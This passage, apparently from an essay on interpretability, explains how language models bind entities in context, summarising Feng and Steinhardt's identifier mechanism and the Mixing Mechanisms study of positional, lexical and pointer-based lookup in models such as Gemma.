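Even if words have separate states, something must record which words belong together. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a mechanism in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). As Wattenberg and Viégas describe it, part of each state acts as an identifier, and two words belong together if their identifiers nearly match. The identifiers might be effectively random. They would then group words, which is one of the things syntax does, without meaning anything by themselves, so they would not be constituents.

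More recent work suggests that models combine several methods. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" followed by a question about who loves pie. A model could find the position of the clause about pie and take the name from there, use "pie" to look up its partner directly, or follow a pointer to "Ann" that it had formed earlier. The pointer is useful because information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the state for "Ann" can't contain anything about the pie.

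Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated these methods by transferring a state between texts chosen so that each method would lead to a different answer. In a small Gemma model with 20 clauses, position largely determined the answer for the first and last clauses, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the indicated position. A formula that combined all three methods predicted the model's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, while treating every clause as equally likely scored 0.5.

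A transformer has distinct tokens of "Ann" and "pie" because it has separate states, but the relation between them depends partly on a graded signal that can point to the wrong clause. A conventional computer, by contrast, doesn't sometimes return the contents of the eleventh cell in its memory when it looks up the tenth.
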